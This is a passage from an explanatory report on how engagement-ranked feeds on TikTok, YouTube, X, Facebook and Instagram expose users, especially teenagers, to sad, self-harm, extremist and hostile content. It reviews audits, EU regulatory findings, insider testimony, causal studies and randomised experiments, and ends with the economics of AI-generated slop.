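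The remaining group began with the 150 terms and halfway through switched to a shorter list of 64, which the researchers associated with overtly depressive or self-harm content. Mental-health videos then became less common on the US accounts. For four of the five accounts, under 1 percent of the recommended videos included a term from the shorter list, so the accounts had almost nothing to rewatch and the feed shifted to other subjects. This counts against the idea that the feed shows users steadily more extreme material. But some of the most extreme posts had no description or hashtags, so the bots couldn't recognise them.

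#### France in 2025

For the second study, a researcher ran three accounts by hand for three to four hours each, in sessions on different days. All three received videos about sadness or disillusionment in the first five minutes, before the researcher had shown any preference. After the researcher had spent 15 to 20 minutes rewatching such videos and skipping others, the feeds were almost entirely about mental health. In the third or fourth hour, both accounts registered as girls received posts that stated or alluded to suicide methods. None of the videos appeared to come from mental health professionals or support organisations.

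The automated part of the study tested a single round of the feedback loop. New accounts played between 150 and 393 videos from one manual account's history, each for as long as the original account had. The researchers then waited 30 minutes and collected 201 recommendations per account without sending TikTok any further reactions. When sad videos that the original account had rewatched made up 4.9 percent of the history, almost 13 percent of the new recommendations were sad. When they made up 7.6 percent, 16 percent of the recommendations were sad.

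Part of that may be what TikTok shows a new 13-year-old in France anyway, since sad videos appeared on the manual accounts from the start. Amnesty International also reports that recommendations of sad videos rose as the viewing history contained more of them. This would be better evidence that the feed responded to what was watched, but each percentage is based on only 402 videos, so the difference between 13 and 16 percent could be chance. The feed responded less to self-harm videos. Popularity doesn't explain the recommendations, because the sad and self-harm videos had fewer views and comments than the harmless ones.

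The manual accounts reached much higher shares than the automated ones, partly because the researcher kept reacting to each new batch. Some of the original videos were no longer available to the automated accounts, and a real phone may send TikTok more information than the automated setup.

Neither study tested body image. Amnesty International cites a 2022 test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in which new accounts with "loseweight" in their names were more likely to receive videos about eating disorders and self-harm.

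#### British 15-year-olds and antisemitic videos

ISD analysts first ran the accounts manually for six 15-minute sessions. In two of these, they searched for topics such as climate protests, illegal immigration or "alpha male" and watched the top three results. A bot then ran each account for 15 minutes a day over two weeks, spending at least a minute on any video that matched the account's interests. Because the analysts used searches, the findings don't show how a feed responds to watch time alone.

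An account focused on male lifestyle influencers received antisemitic conspiracy theories after about an hour. One focused on left-wing topics received videos with speeches by a former Hamas spokesman after an hour and a half, although nobody had searched for anything about the Middle East. A third account, which ISD classed as far right, had been used to search for antisemitic code words, so the antisemitic videos it received are less surprising.

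*Amplifying Antisemitism* doesn't give the antisemitic share of the TikTok videos. Most of the antisemitic material was in a group ISD labelled "conspiracy theories", which made up about 3 percent of the videos it sorted by theme. Accounts with no interest in politics were much less likely to receive this material.

The influencer account also received "looksmaxxing" videos, which urge boys to improve their appearance, very soon after its searches. It also received a video about a trend that often encourages suicide. The account's feed therefore combined videos about masculinity, appearance and self-harm, but the study didn't measure how often this happened.

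### What test accounts can't show about real users

A test account shows how the feed responds to a pattern of behavior the researcher chose, but not how many teenagers behave that way. Few would rewatch every sad video and skip everything else, and the 2023 accounts with mixed interests suggest that mixed viewing changes the results a great deal. But real users also like, share, search and follow, which could narrow a feed faster than rewatching alone. A bot also has no tastes of its own, so it can't reproduce the process the DeepMind researchers modelled, in which exposure strengthens interest.

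Because a bot can't become depressed, the 2025 study relied on interviews for evidence of harm. It interviewed three young people who had experienced depression or self-harm, and parents, including those of two girls who died by suicide. The researchers found them through a group of families who are suing TikTok. The interviewees described what a feed of this kind was like for someone already struggling, but the interviews can't show how common such cases are or what would have happened without the videos.

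Amnesty International also commissioned a survey of 1,000 people aged 13 to 25 in France. Sixty-nine percent said they had tried to avoid toxic content on social media, but only one in five said they had succeeded. The survey covered every platform and relied on respondents' own idea of what was toxic, so it is weak evidence about TikTok's algorithm.

One record of real viewing comes from Instagram. Molly Russell, a British girl, died at 14 after viewing 16,000 posts there in six months. About 13 percent of them, or roughly eleven a day, related to suicide, depression or self-harm. A coroner found that social media had contributed to her death. Meta, which owns Instagram, told the inquest that the content was "nuanced and complicated" and that people with suicidal thoughts should be able to express them. The share was lower than in most of the TikTok tests, but the posts may have been categorized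 differently, and one death can't establish what level is safe or dangerous.

According to an internal review obtained by Bloomberg and described in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026), TikTok withheld changes intended to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects from about 10 percent of its users, who served as a control group. The group included Chase Nasca, who died by suicide in February 2022, aged 16. His feed had shown him a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. By comparing this group with other users, TikTok could measure how much the changes altered real people's feeds, which outsiders can't do with test accounts.

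### The European Commission's three findings

The European Commission, the EU's executive, opened an investigation into TikTok on 19 February 2024 under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. In 2026 the Commission issued three preliminary findings against the company.

A spokesman announced preliminary findings on TikTok's addictive design at the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 06/02/2026* (2026). They covered infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and TikTok's highly personalised recommendations. The Commission said in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* that TikTok needed to change its basic design, for instance by phasing out infinite scroll and adding effective breaks, including at night. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely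 meritless", according to The Journal's *EU tells TikTok it needs to change 'addictive' design*.

The July finding concerned who can see what minors post. *European Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026), a notice from Malta's data protection regulator (IDPC), dates it to 24 July. Minors could make their accounts visible to everyone, including people without a TikTok account, and the "For You" feed could recommend videos by 16- and 17-year-olds to anyone. The European Commission wants TikTok to stop recommending minors' videos in that feed and, by default, to show them only to people the minor has accepted.

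#### The rabbit-hole finding of 6 November

In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the European Commission alleges that the more someone interacts with one type of content, the more the feed recommends similar content. It says this can damage mental health when the repeated subject is sadness, isolation or body image, especially for minors and vulnerable adults.

Officials told reporters that they had deliberately examined videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules. As Martin reports, their examples included "what I eat in a day" videos and "SkinnyTok", a trend about being thin. One such video may do no harm, but officials argued that hundreds or thousands in a row could. Removing videos that break the rules wouldn't solve this problem, because these videos follow the rules.

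According to the Commission, TikTok had identified some of these risks but failed to analyse them properly. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, explains that the company's 2025 risk report gave little information about what people saw after watching a first video on a theme, such as how often similar videos followed or whether they became more extreme. TikTok acknowledged in the report that repeated viewing of what it calls "concentrated content" could harm well-being even when every video was allowed. But it gave a single rating, medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them, to a broad category that also included extended use, social comparison and dangerous challenges.

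The Commission also found TikTok's safeguards inadequate. The main one, "dispersion", is meant to stop the feed from recommending a series of similar videos on sensitive themes. Officials said that dispersion was ineffective, that refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and that pressing "not interested" stopped working after a while. Amnesty International also found no sign in the 2025 tests that anything was breaking up the stream of sad videos.

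Isola points out that the medium rating drew on the number of videos TikTok had removed for breaking rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges, whereas dispersion deals with videos that stay up. TikTok could remove every video that breaks its rules and still show someone five permitted videos in a row about feeling worthless. The company also doesn't say how many similar videos it allows before dispersion takes effect.

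European Commission officials want TikTok to base recommendations more on what people explicitly say they want and less on signals such as viewing time. They described the case as the first in which EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender. Their investigation drew on internal company documents and an analysis of about 20,000 videos, with help from psychologists and psychiatrists. This is much more evidence than outside researchers have had, but the Commission is keeping its test methods secret so that platforms can't game them, which means outsiders can't yet check how it reached its conclusions.

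TikTok rejected the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026). The findings are not final. IT-Online explained after the February finding that TikTok can examine the investigation files and reply in writing, and that the Commission also consults a board of national regulators. If the Commission then confirms its view, it can fine the company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, depending on how serious, long-lasting and repeated the breach was. TikTok doesn't publish its global revenue, so the maximum fine in euros isn't publicly known.

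### Competition for attention

A platform that makes its feed less repetitive may lose viewing time to one that doesn't. Suppose two apps each get 50 minutes of a person's day while both limit borderline content, the industry's term for harmful but legal posts. If one lifts its limits, it gets 55 minutes and the other gets 45. The other then lifts its limits too, and both return to 50 minutes, with more borderline content on each. Whichever app restores its limits first loses five minutes.

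More than a dozen insiders described this kind of pressure in the BBC's March 2026 report, which OSnews' *Meta and TikTok let harmful content rise after evidence outrage drove engagement* (2026) credits to Marianna Spring and Mike Radford. A former Meta engineer, whom the BBC calls Tim, had worked on reducing borderline content. He said a senior vice-president decided to stop limiting such posts if people were engaging with them, because Meta was losing to TikTok. "They sort of told us that it's because the stock price is down," he said.

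Matt Motyl, a former senior researcher at Meta, said the company launched Instagram Reels, its answer to TikTok, in 2020 without sufficient safeguards. He gave the BBC an internal study that found bullying and harassment were 75 percent more prevalent in comments on Reels than on the main Instagram feed, hate speech 19 percent more prevalent, and violence and incitement 7 percent more prevalent. Another former employee said Meta put 700 staff into expanding Reels while refusing to give safety teams two child-protection specialists and ten people to work on elections. Motyl said that safety staff needed the Reels team's agreement to launch protective features, and that the team had reason to refuse because toxic posts got more engagement.

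Ding said TikTok's engineers tried to improve the algorithm almost every week to gain market share. Over that time he began seeing more borderline posts, which appeared only after someone had browsed for a while. He compared his team to people who build a car's engine and rely on others to make the brakes.

Meta told the BBC it was wrong to suggest that the company deliberately amplified harmful content for financial gain, and pointed to its investment in safety and its protected accounts for teenagers. TikTok called the allegations "fabricated claims". It said that teenagers' accounts have more than 50 safety settings switched on automatically, and that its technology helps prevent people from ever seeing harmful content.

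The internal documents support parts of this testimony better than others. According to one Meta study, when posts provoke outrage and so get more engagement, "our algorithms presume that users like that content and want more of it". This confirms the company knew its ranking could misread a strong reaction. The figures on Reels cover comments, not the videos the algorithm chose. The claim that Meta loosened its limits because of TikTok rests mainly on one anonymous engineer's account. None of the insiders spoke specifically about feeds full of sad videos.

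Companies also have a commercial reason to be careful. At a British parliamentary hearing on 24 March, recorded in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), members asked whether misinformation was good for business. Executives from TikTok and Meta said no, because advertisers don't want to appear beside it, and TikTok's Alistair Law called a safe environment a "commercial imperative". This gives a platform a reason to remove posts that would embarrass an advertiser, but much less reason to interrupt a long run of "what I eat in a day" videos, since an advertiser would probably be happy to appear beside any one of them.

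## How much of the drift the algorithm causes

When a test account rewatches sad videos, TikTok shows it more of them. A real teenager with a similar feed might also search for sad videos, follow people who post them and get links from friends, so the feed alone doesn't show how much the ranking contributed. To say that an algorithm caused someone's exposure to harmful content is to say that the same person, over the same period, would have seen less of it under another ranking:

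effect of the ranking = exposure under the actual ranking − exposure under the alternative

Nobody can observe one person under two rankings at once, so researchers have to estimate what would have happened under the ranking the person didn't see. Much of their disagreement comes from how they make this estimate and which alternative ranking they choose for comparison.

View counts don't show how many views recommendations cause. Suppose a conspiracy video has a million views, 700,000 of them through recommendations. If 600,000 of those viewers would have found it anyway, through a search or a link, the recommendations added only 100,000 views, but the count would be the same if they had added all 700,000. Critics often quote a figure that 70 percent of watch time on YouTube comes from recommendations, which *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues,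 2022) traces to YouTube itself. This figure has the same weakness, because it includes people clicking on the latest video from a channel they already subscribe to.

### The choice of baseline

In this invented example, a person's engagement-ranked feed has 12 hostile posts per 100:

| Alternative | Hostile posts per 100 | Effect of engagement ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Newest posts from the accounts the person follows | 9 | +3 |
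| Newest posts from the accounts they would have followed without recommendations | 6 | +6 |
| The same feed with hostile posts moved down | 2 | +10 |
| Posts the person would seek out unaided | 15 | −3 |

Researchers could correctly report that the algorithm moderates what this person sees if they used the last baseline, or that it makes things much worse if they compared the feed with one that moves hostile posts down.

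Twitter had an unusually good baseline because it kept a random group of users, with nearly 2 million accounts active each day, on a newest-first feed. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) used this group to measure how much extra exposure ranking gave politicians. In six of the seven countries studied, the mainstream right gained more exposure than the mainstream left.

Even this baseline combines two effects. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024) points out that an algorithmic timeline reorders and filters posts from accounts a person follows, and also adds posts from accounts they don't. If two of the three extra hostile posts in the table's top row came from accounts the person doesn't follow, removing such posts would undo most of the increase without changing how the feed ranks the rest.

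### The dispute over YouTube

In 2018, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote in the New York Times that YouTube might be one of the most powerful radicalising instruments of the century. Researchers tested this claim in different ways over the next five years.

#### Comment trails and random walks

In *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2019) tracked people through 72 million comments on 349 channels. The channels covered ordinary media and three political groups. The "Intellectual Dark Web" were podcasters and academics who discussed subjects such as race and IQ. The "alt-lite" flirted with white-supremacist ideas but denied holding them, and the "alt-right" held them openly.

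Among people who in 2017 had commented only on videos from the two milder groups and could be tracked into 2018, about 12 percent commented on alt-right videos that year. The figure was about 5 percent for people who had commented only on media channels. Roughly 40 percent of alt-right commenters in 2018 had started out in the milder groups.

These trails show that people moved, but not why. Someone might have clicked on a recommendation, followed a link from another site or looked up a guest from a favorite podcast. To examine the recommendations, the team had a program follow them in random walks. Starting from an alt-lite channel and following five channel recommendations, the program found an alt-right channel about 4 percent of the time. With video recommendations, it did so in about one walk in 2,000. The program had no viewing history, so YouTube couldn't personalise its suggestions,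 and the team declined to make bold claims about the algorithm's role.

#### A browsing panel

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2020), in *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube*, studied the desktop browsing records of 309,813 Americans from 2016 to 2019. They reasoned that if recommendations pulled people toward the far right, far-right videos would become more common as a session went on. In sessions of 20 or more videos, far-right videos were spread almost evenly, with slightly more near the start. They were no more common in long sessions than in short ones.

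The team then looked at the page each person had visited just before a far-right video. It was another YouTube video 36 percent of the time, the YouTube homepage 8 percent and an outside website 41 percent. The homepage is also personalized, so the recommender could have led to around 44 percent of these views. The same figure for mainstream left-wing channels is 51 percent, which makes it hard to argue that the recommender favored the far right in particular. But the records didn't include suggestions that viewers ignored, and people with several tabs open may have reached some of the "outside" views through recommendations.

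A session test would also miss a drift that built up through the homepage over months. The far-right audience did not grow after 2016, but far-right channels' share of all YouTube watch time rose from 0.17 to 0.30 percent. Viewers may have become more interested on their own, or the feed may have shown them more far-right videos, and browsing records can't separate the two.

#### Recommendations recorded by volunteers

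Volunteers can supply the missing recommendations by donating their data. In the second half of 2020, Chen and colleagues had 1,181 Americans install a browser extension that recorded what they watched and what YouTube recommended alongside it. The team used experts' lists to class some channels as "extremist" and others as "alternative", a label for channels that present discredited views as unfairly marginalised.

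They also gave "rabbit hole" a strict definition, made of four conditions applied one after another:

| Condition added | Share of all video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| The person followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist channel | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| It took them to a more extreme category than they were watching | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| They did not subscribe to that channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
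| They did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

Most of the audience had already sought out such channels. Subscribers to at least one alternative channel accounted for 93 percent of views of alternative videos, and the equivalent figure for extremist videos was 85 percent. About half of the views of each kind came from outside YouTube.

The definition counts single steps by newcomers, so it leaves out repetition. On pages showing an extremist video, 41 percent of recommendations led to other extremist videos. The feed kept recommending the same kind of content to people already watching it, which is the other common meaning of "rabbit hole". The subscriptions are also ambiguous, because an earlier recommendation may have prompted them. Chen and colleagues present their figures as lower bounds, and 3 percent of an audience of 100 million would still be 3 million people.

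#### Test accounts with a political history

A researcher can rule out the viewer's taste as a cause of the drift by scripting everything the viewer does. Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, ran 100,000 automated browsers. Each browser watched 100 videos from one part of the political spectrum, for 30 seconds each, and then followed the "up next" suggestion up to 20 times.

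The homepages often matched the accounts' politics. The top suggestion was very right-wing for 65.5 percent of the very right-wing accounts, and very left-wing for 58 percent of the very left-wing ones. But the videos hardly became more extreme along the trail. On a scale from −1 to +1, the average like-minded video moved from 0.77 to 0.79 on the far right and from −0.75 to −0.79 on the far left.

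The preprint of this study, *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues, 2022), reported shifts from 0.78 to 0.83 and from −0.80 to −0.86, and concluded that YouTube directed people to "increasingly radical content". The published version calls the shifts statistically significant but small. People who cite the study as proof of radicalisation often rely on the preprint's wording.

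The published version does report a rise in recommendations from channels that earlier researchers had listed as problematic, from 1.2 percent at the first step to 2.5 percent at the tenth. About 36 percent of the accounts received at least one such recommendation. The two figures are compatible because small risks add up, as they did with the Elsagate videos, and a 2 percent chance per step becomes 33 percent over 20 steps. The list was broad, though, and included socialists and religious conservatives as well as white nationalists and followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory. The accounts also accepted every recommendation, so the results can't show how often real people follow such a series of recommendations.

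#### Bots that copy a real viewer

*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) used the watch histories of 125 real viewers, most of them consumers of far-right videos. Four bots watched the first 60 videos from each viewer's history, so YouTube had the same information about all four. One bot then watched the viewer's next 60 videos, while the other three followed YouTube's recommendations. Of those three, one chose the top sidebar suggestion, one a random sidebar suggestion and one a random homepage suggestion.

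On average, the bots that followed YouTube's recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real viewers did. The gap was small for centrists and grew with the amount of far-right content in the viewer's history. Under the top-suggestion rule, each far-right video in the first 60 widened the gap by about 0.003 on the partisanship scale, so about 27 of them widened it by one standard deviation.

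The team also tested how quickly YouTube stops recommending videos based on an old interest. After bots with a far-right history switched to a centrist's viewing pattern, far-right videos nearly disappeared from the sidebar within 30 to 40 videos. The homepage kept showing a few throughout the 90 videos the team observed, and far-right recommendations there took longer to decline for bots with longer far-right histories.

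The baseline in this design is the viewer's own choices, as in the last row of the invented table, and those include clicks on recommendations. If a viewer picks the most partisan of 30 sidebar suggestions, the method counts that pick as the viewer's preference, even though the recommender supplied the options. The result is good evidence that passively accepting YouTube's suggestions would have made far-right viewers' viewing milder, but it doesn't show what they would have watched if YouTube had ranked its videos differently.

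### Why the YouTube results can all be right

It can be true both that 40 percent of alt-right commenters came from milder channels and that the rabbit-hole rate is 3 percent. Suppose that 60 of 10,000 viewers move from milder channels to extreme ones, and another 90 reach the extreme channels in other ways. Then 40 percent of the extreme audience came from milder channels, but only 0.6 percent of all viewers made that move. Neither percentage measures how many of the 60 moved because of a recommendation.

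The studies also cover different periods. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues collected recommendations between May and July 2019, the year YouTube began demoting what it calls borderline content. The volunteers' recordings and the experiment with copied histories came later, and nobody can rebuild the earlier system to test it. The browsing panel covers 2016 to 2019 and is the best evidence against a strong effect on ordinary viewers in those years, but it can't show what YouTube was recommending.

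*Systematic review*, a review of the earlier literature, concluded that YouTube's recommender "can facilitate pathways to problematic content". That conclusion still holds, and later studies mostly address how many people follow such a pathway and whether they would have reached the same videos without the recommender.

### Randomised experiments

If researchers assign people to different rankings at random, the groups are alike on average, so researchers can use each group to estimate what would have happened to the other under a different ranking. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, did this on a replica of YouTube, with 8,883 participants in four experiments. In three of these, people watched videos about gun control or the minimum wage and chose each next video from four suggestions. For one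 group, three of the four suggestions took the same side as the video they had just watched. For the other, the suggestions were split evenly between the two sides.

The slanted version changed what people watched and how long they stayed, but had no detectable polarising effect on their opinions. The team also found no substantial effect in the remaining experiment, which compared videos of constant extremity with increasingly extreme ones. These results suggest that a recommender can change what people see without changing what they think, at least over a session of 15 to 30 minutes. They can't rule out an effect that takes months.

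Experiments on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election lasted longer and also found little effect. According to *Opinion dynamics* (2025), neither showing people less from like-minded sources nor showing them fewer reshared posts reduced polarised attitudes. Costa, writing for Bocconi University, reports that switching off Facebook's algorithm also had no measurable effect on political attitudes.

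#### Moving hostile posts up or down

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tried a narrower change in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, a preprint of a study later published in *Science*. Affective polarisation means hostility toward people in the other party. A browser extension intercepted each participant's "For You" feed on X, and a language model was used to identify political posts that expressed attitudes such as partisan animosity or support for undemocratic practices. These posts made up about 11 percent of what people saw.

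The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 participants, whose feeds were left unchanged for the first three days. In one trial, the extension then pushed these posts far down the feed for half of the participants. In the other, it added more of these posts.

| | Posts pushed down | Posts added |
|---|---|---|
| Change in exposure to hostile political posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth toward the other party afterwards (0 to 100) | +2.1 | −2.5 |
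| Anger while scrolling (0 to 100) | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness while scrolling (0 to 100) | −3.7 | +4.4 |

The team equates two degrees of warmth with about three years of change in American attitudes. But the estimates are imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval for the +2.1 runs from 0.15 to 4.06, so the true effect could be almost nothing or twice as large. Removing nearly all of these posts also had about the same effect as adding a modest number, which is odd. The effects on emotion did not appear in the survey after the experiment.

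The trial is direct evidence that the same people feel differently when their feed is ranked another way. But it compared X's feed with one designed to avoid hostility, so it doesn't show that X's algorithm put the hostile posts there. Measured engagement did not change significantly, though the trial was too small to rule out a modest loss.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) extended this approach to five alternative rankings, four designed to reduce polarisation and one that added news. Overall, the rankings reduced polarisation and had statistically significant effects on positive experiences and time spent on the platforms.

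#### Turning X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active X users in the United States (4,965 people, according to Nature Asia) to the algorithmic feed or the chronological one for about seven weeks. Some participants had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand and others the chronological one, so the team could study the effect of switching the algorithm on separately from the effect of switching it off.

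Switching on X’s feed algorithm raised engagement and moved users' opinions to the right. *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm* reports that these users became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans considered important, such as immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect.

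People who received the algorithmic feed began following conservative activists and kept following them after the algorithm was switched off. The newest-first feed they returned to therefore differed from the one they would have had if they had never used the algorithm. In the invented table, this is the difference between 9 hostile posts and 6. These lasting follows may also explain the null result on Facebook, where the experiment switched the algorithm off for people who had used it for years.

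The University of St.Gallen, where Hodler works, notes that the study found strong effects on current issues but none on which party people identified with. Affective polarisation didn't change either, according to *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026). This doesn't contradict the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, who singled out hostile posts instead of replacing the whole ranking. *Counterfactual assessment* also models a chronological feed, in which engagement falls on average but rises in about a third of the months. A one-month trial could therefore wrongly suggest that a chronological feed raises engagement.

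#### What X's ranking adds

Audits that compare X's two feeds help explain these results. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) found 39 percent more toxic content and 32 percent more polarising content in "For You" than in the same accounts' newest-first feeds. This agrees with the survey by Milli and colleagues, in which ranked tweets were angrier than the newest ones. But left-leaning accounts also received over 22 percent more right-leaning content under the algorithm, the opposite of what would happen if it only showed people their own side.

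*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) compared feeds collected from real users, rather than test accounts, before Twitter became X. Attention was more concentrated under the algorithm, and much of the difference came from extra exposure for Elon Musk, the platform's owner. This kind of audit measures exposure for the same viewer at the same moment, but it takes the list of followed accounts as given.

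### Short video

Findings from YouTube's older design may not apply to short-video feeds such as TikTok's "For You". Much of the extreme viewing in the 2020 recordings came from outside links and subscriptions, which can't explain as much on a feed where the recommender picks every video. Viewers' tastes can still explain extreme viewing on such a feed, because the recommender responds to them.

Audits have found these feeds drifting in different directions. *A Keyframe-Based Approach for Auditing Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations* (2025) cites research in which recommendations moved quickly from a controversial starting video to apolitical ones. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) describes earlier work in which some audits found feeds moving people toward more extreme material, while others found feeds returning to popular, mainstream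 videos.

The TikTok audit addresses this by testing whether the feed promotes polarising topics as strongly as popular neutral ones. Suppose an account that lingers on cookery gets a feed that is 40 percent cookery. If an account that lingers on immigration gets a feed that is 40 percent immigration, the algorithm is amplifying interests in general. If that second feed is 60 percent immigration, the algorithm is promoting the divisive topic more. Amplifying all interests equally can still do harm when the interest is self-harm.

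### User demand and vulnerable minorities

Researchers who stress demand have the stronger case about typical viewers of political videos on YouTube since 2019. Few newcomers follow recommendations to extreme channels, most views come from subscribers, and bots that accept YouTube's suggestions end up with milder videos than the people they copied. This evidence contradicts the claim that YouTube's algorithm was radicalising its users en masse. Still, ranking does more than reflect what people already want, since the experiments on X changed people's opinions, feelings and follow lists by changing what the feed showed them.

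Critics reply that averages can hide the people who matter most. Suppose an algorithm reduces the time 990 people spend watching harmful content by one minute a day, but increases it by an hour a day for ten others. The average change is (600 − 990) / 1,000, a fall of about 0.4 minutes a day, so the algorithm would look beneficial in a study that reported only the average.

For far-right videos, there is some evidence against this reply. The experiment with copied histories oversampled the heaviest viewers, and the moderating effect it found was largest among them. Chen and colleagues found extreme viewing concentrated in people who had expressed high levels of sexism and racial resentment two years earlier. The reply is stronger for a teenager with depression, since none of these YouTube studies measured exposure to self-harm videos and most covered only desktop browsing.

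Sample size is another obstacle. In the 2020 recordings, about seven of the 1,181 participants (0.6 percent) accounted for 80 percent of the time spent on extremist videos. If an algorithm badly harmed one user in a thousand, a study of that size would probably include only one of them. A platform that ran the same comparison on a million users would include about a thousand.

Like Facebook's internal tests, all of these methods treat the supply of content as fixed, so they miss any effect the ranking has on what creators make. Haroon and colleagues describe radicalisation on YouTube as an interplay of supply and demand, in which payments to creators encourage them to produce more problematic content. If a channel exists only because the ranking made it profitable, the ranking is partly responsible even for views from loyal subscribers, but an experiment on individual viewers would count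 those views as demand.

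## Content generated by AI to win engagement

An engagement-ranked feed can reward a certain kind of video, but someone still has to make it. The reply girls had to film every response, and the Elsagate producers that reporters traced had employees. Text-to-video models, which turn a written description into a clip, remove most of this work. Some people use them to make AI slop, cheap AI-generated content published in bulk to collect views.

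### The cost of a failed video

*Measured from the feed* (Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an AI-generated video uses about 100 watt-hours of electricity, counting idle hardware, training and storage. At an assumed price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity costs one cent. The hardware adds to the cost, and a finished upload may combine several clips, but an uploader can now afford to have most videos fail.

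A simple model shows what this changes. Suppose an uploader spends c on each video and a share h of the videos become hits with V views each. The rest earn nothing, and the platform pays R per thousand views. Then

profit per video = h × V × R / 1,000 − c

break-even hit rate = 1,000 × c / (V × R)

In the illustrative numbers below, a hit gets 200,000 views and the platform pays 50 cents per thousand, so each hit earns $100.

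| Cost of each video | Break-even hit rate | Result of 1,000 videos if 1% are hits |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | 1 in 2 | $49,000 loss |
| $5 | 1 in 20 | $4,000 loss |
| $0.50 | 1 in 200 | $500 profit |
| $0.05 | 1 in 2,000 | $950 profit |

Someone who spends $50 on a video needs a good idea of what people want to watch. If a video costs 50 cents, the uploader can post 1,000 variants and make money even if 990 fail, without knowing why the other ten worked. Posting more videos also makes success more predictable. With a hit rate of 1 percent, ten videos have about a 10 percent chance of at least one hit, while 300 videos have a 95 percent chance.

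The uploader can then ask the model for more videos like the ones that succeeded. If 5 percent of these copies succeed, the average profit on a video that costs 50 cents to make rises from $0.50 to $4.50, so the next batch will probably be mostly copies. Other uploaders can see the hit and copy it too.

Platforms sort new uploads for free by trying them out on viewers. If each of the 990 failures is shown 200 times for five seconds, together they take up 275 hours of viewers' time, which the uploader's calculation leaves out.

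Competition reduces the profit by increasing the number of videos. Suppose viewers have enough attention for 1,000 hits a day on one theme, worth $100,000 in total. Uploaders will keep joining until the average video earns only what it costs to make. That happens at 2,000 uploads a day if each video costs $50, but at 200,000 if each costs 50 cents, when only 0.5 percent of videos are hits. People watch no more than before, but the platform has 100 times as many videos to sort.

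These examples understate the real cost because they leave out the uploader's time and the risk that the platform closes the account. Costs may also rise if viewers come to expect longer and sharper videos. In the main scenario in *Measured from the feed*, the electricity used per video, including overheads, grows almost sixfold between 2026 and 2030 despite more efficient technology. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for a video in 2030 would still cost only about 6 cents.

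AI-generated videos can also be more profitable than human-made ones even if they are less engaging. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026) models a creator who can make a video by hand for c, with a quality of 1, or use AI for a fraction of the cost, δc, with a quality of v. If revenue is proportional to quality and the handmade video earns r, AI is the more profitable choice when

r × (1 − v) < c × (1 − δ)

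If a handmade video costs $50 and earns $80, an AI version that costs 50 cents is more profitable as long as it earns more than about 38% as much revenue (v > 0.38). That doesn't count any extra videos the creator makes in the time saved. "Quality" in this model means whatever draws engagement, so a misleading clip can score well.

Generative AI also lets people show things that nobody could acceptably film. Christian (2026) reported in *Meta Is Allowing Horrifying AI-Generated Videos of Adults Beating Children* that Facebook was hosting huge numbers of these videos, that they were going viral, and that Meta was taking down very few.

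### Who earns from AI slop

Tang and Wikström, researchers at Queensland University of Technology, describe AI slop as lucrative for its makers and for the platforms that host it. A growing number of middlemen also profit by teaching newcomers to make it, and their income depends more on finding new students than on whether any particular video succeeds.

*Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026) points out that TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram fund slop through their payments to creators while building their own AI creation tools. Creators who depend on these platforms for income may have to make slop too when their competitors do.

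Most of these payments depend on attention, no matter how the creator made the video. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) calls them "source-blind rewards". YouTube requires creators to disclose realistic AI-generated content, but it says that disclosure doesn't limit a video's audience or its eligibility to earn money. In the break-even example, a label would therefore leave R unchanged, and it could reduce V only if viewers who see it choose to watch something else.

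*Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found that Medium, Pixiv and Reddit prohibit people from earning money on any AI-generated content, partly because they consider it low-quality or unoriginal. None of the three is mainly a video service. Only Medium and SoundCloud explicitly mention detecting AI-generated content that breaks their payment rules.

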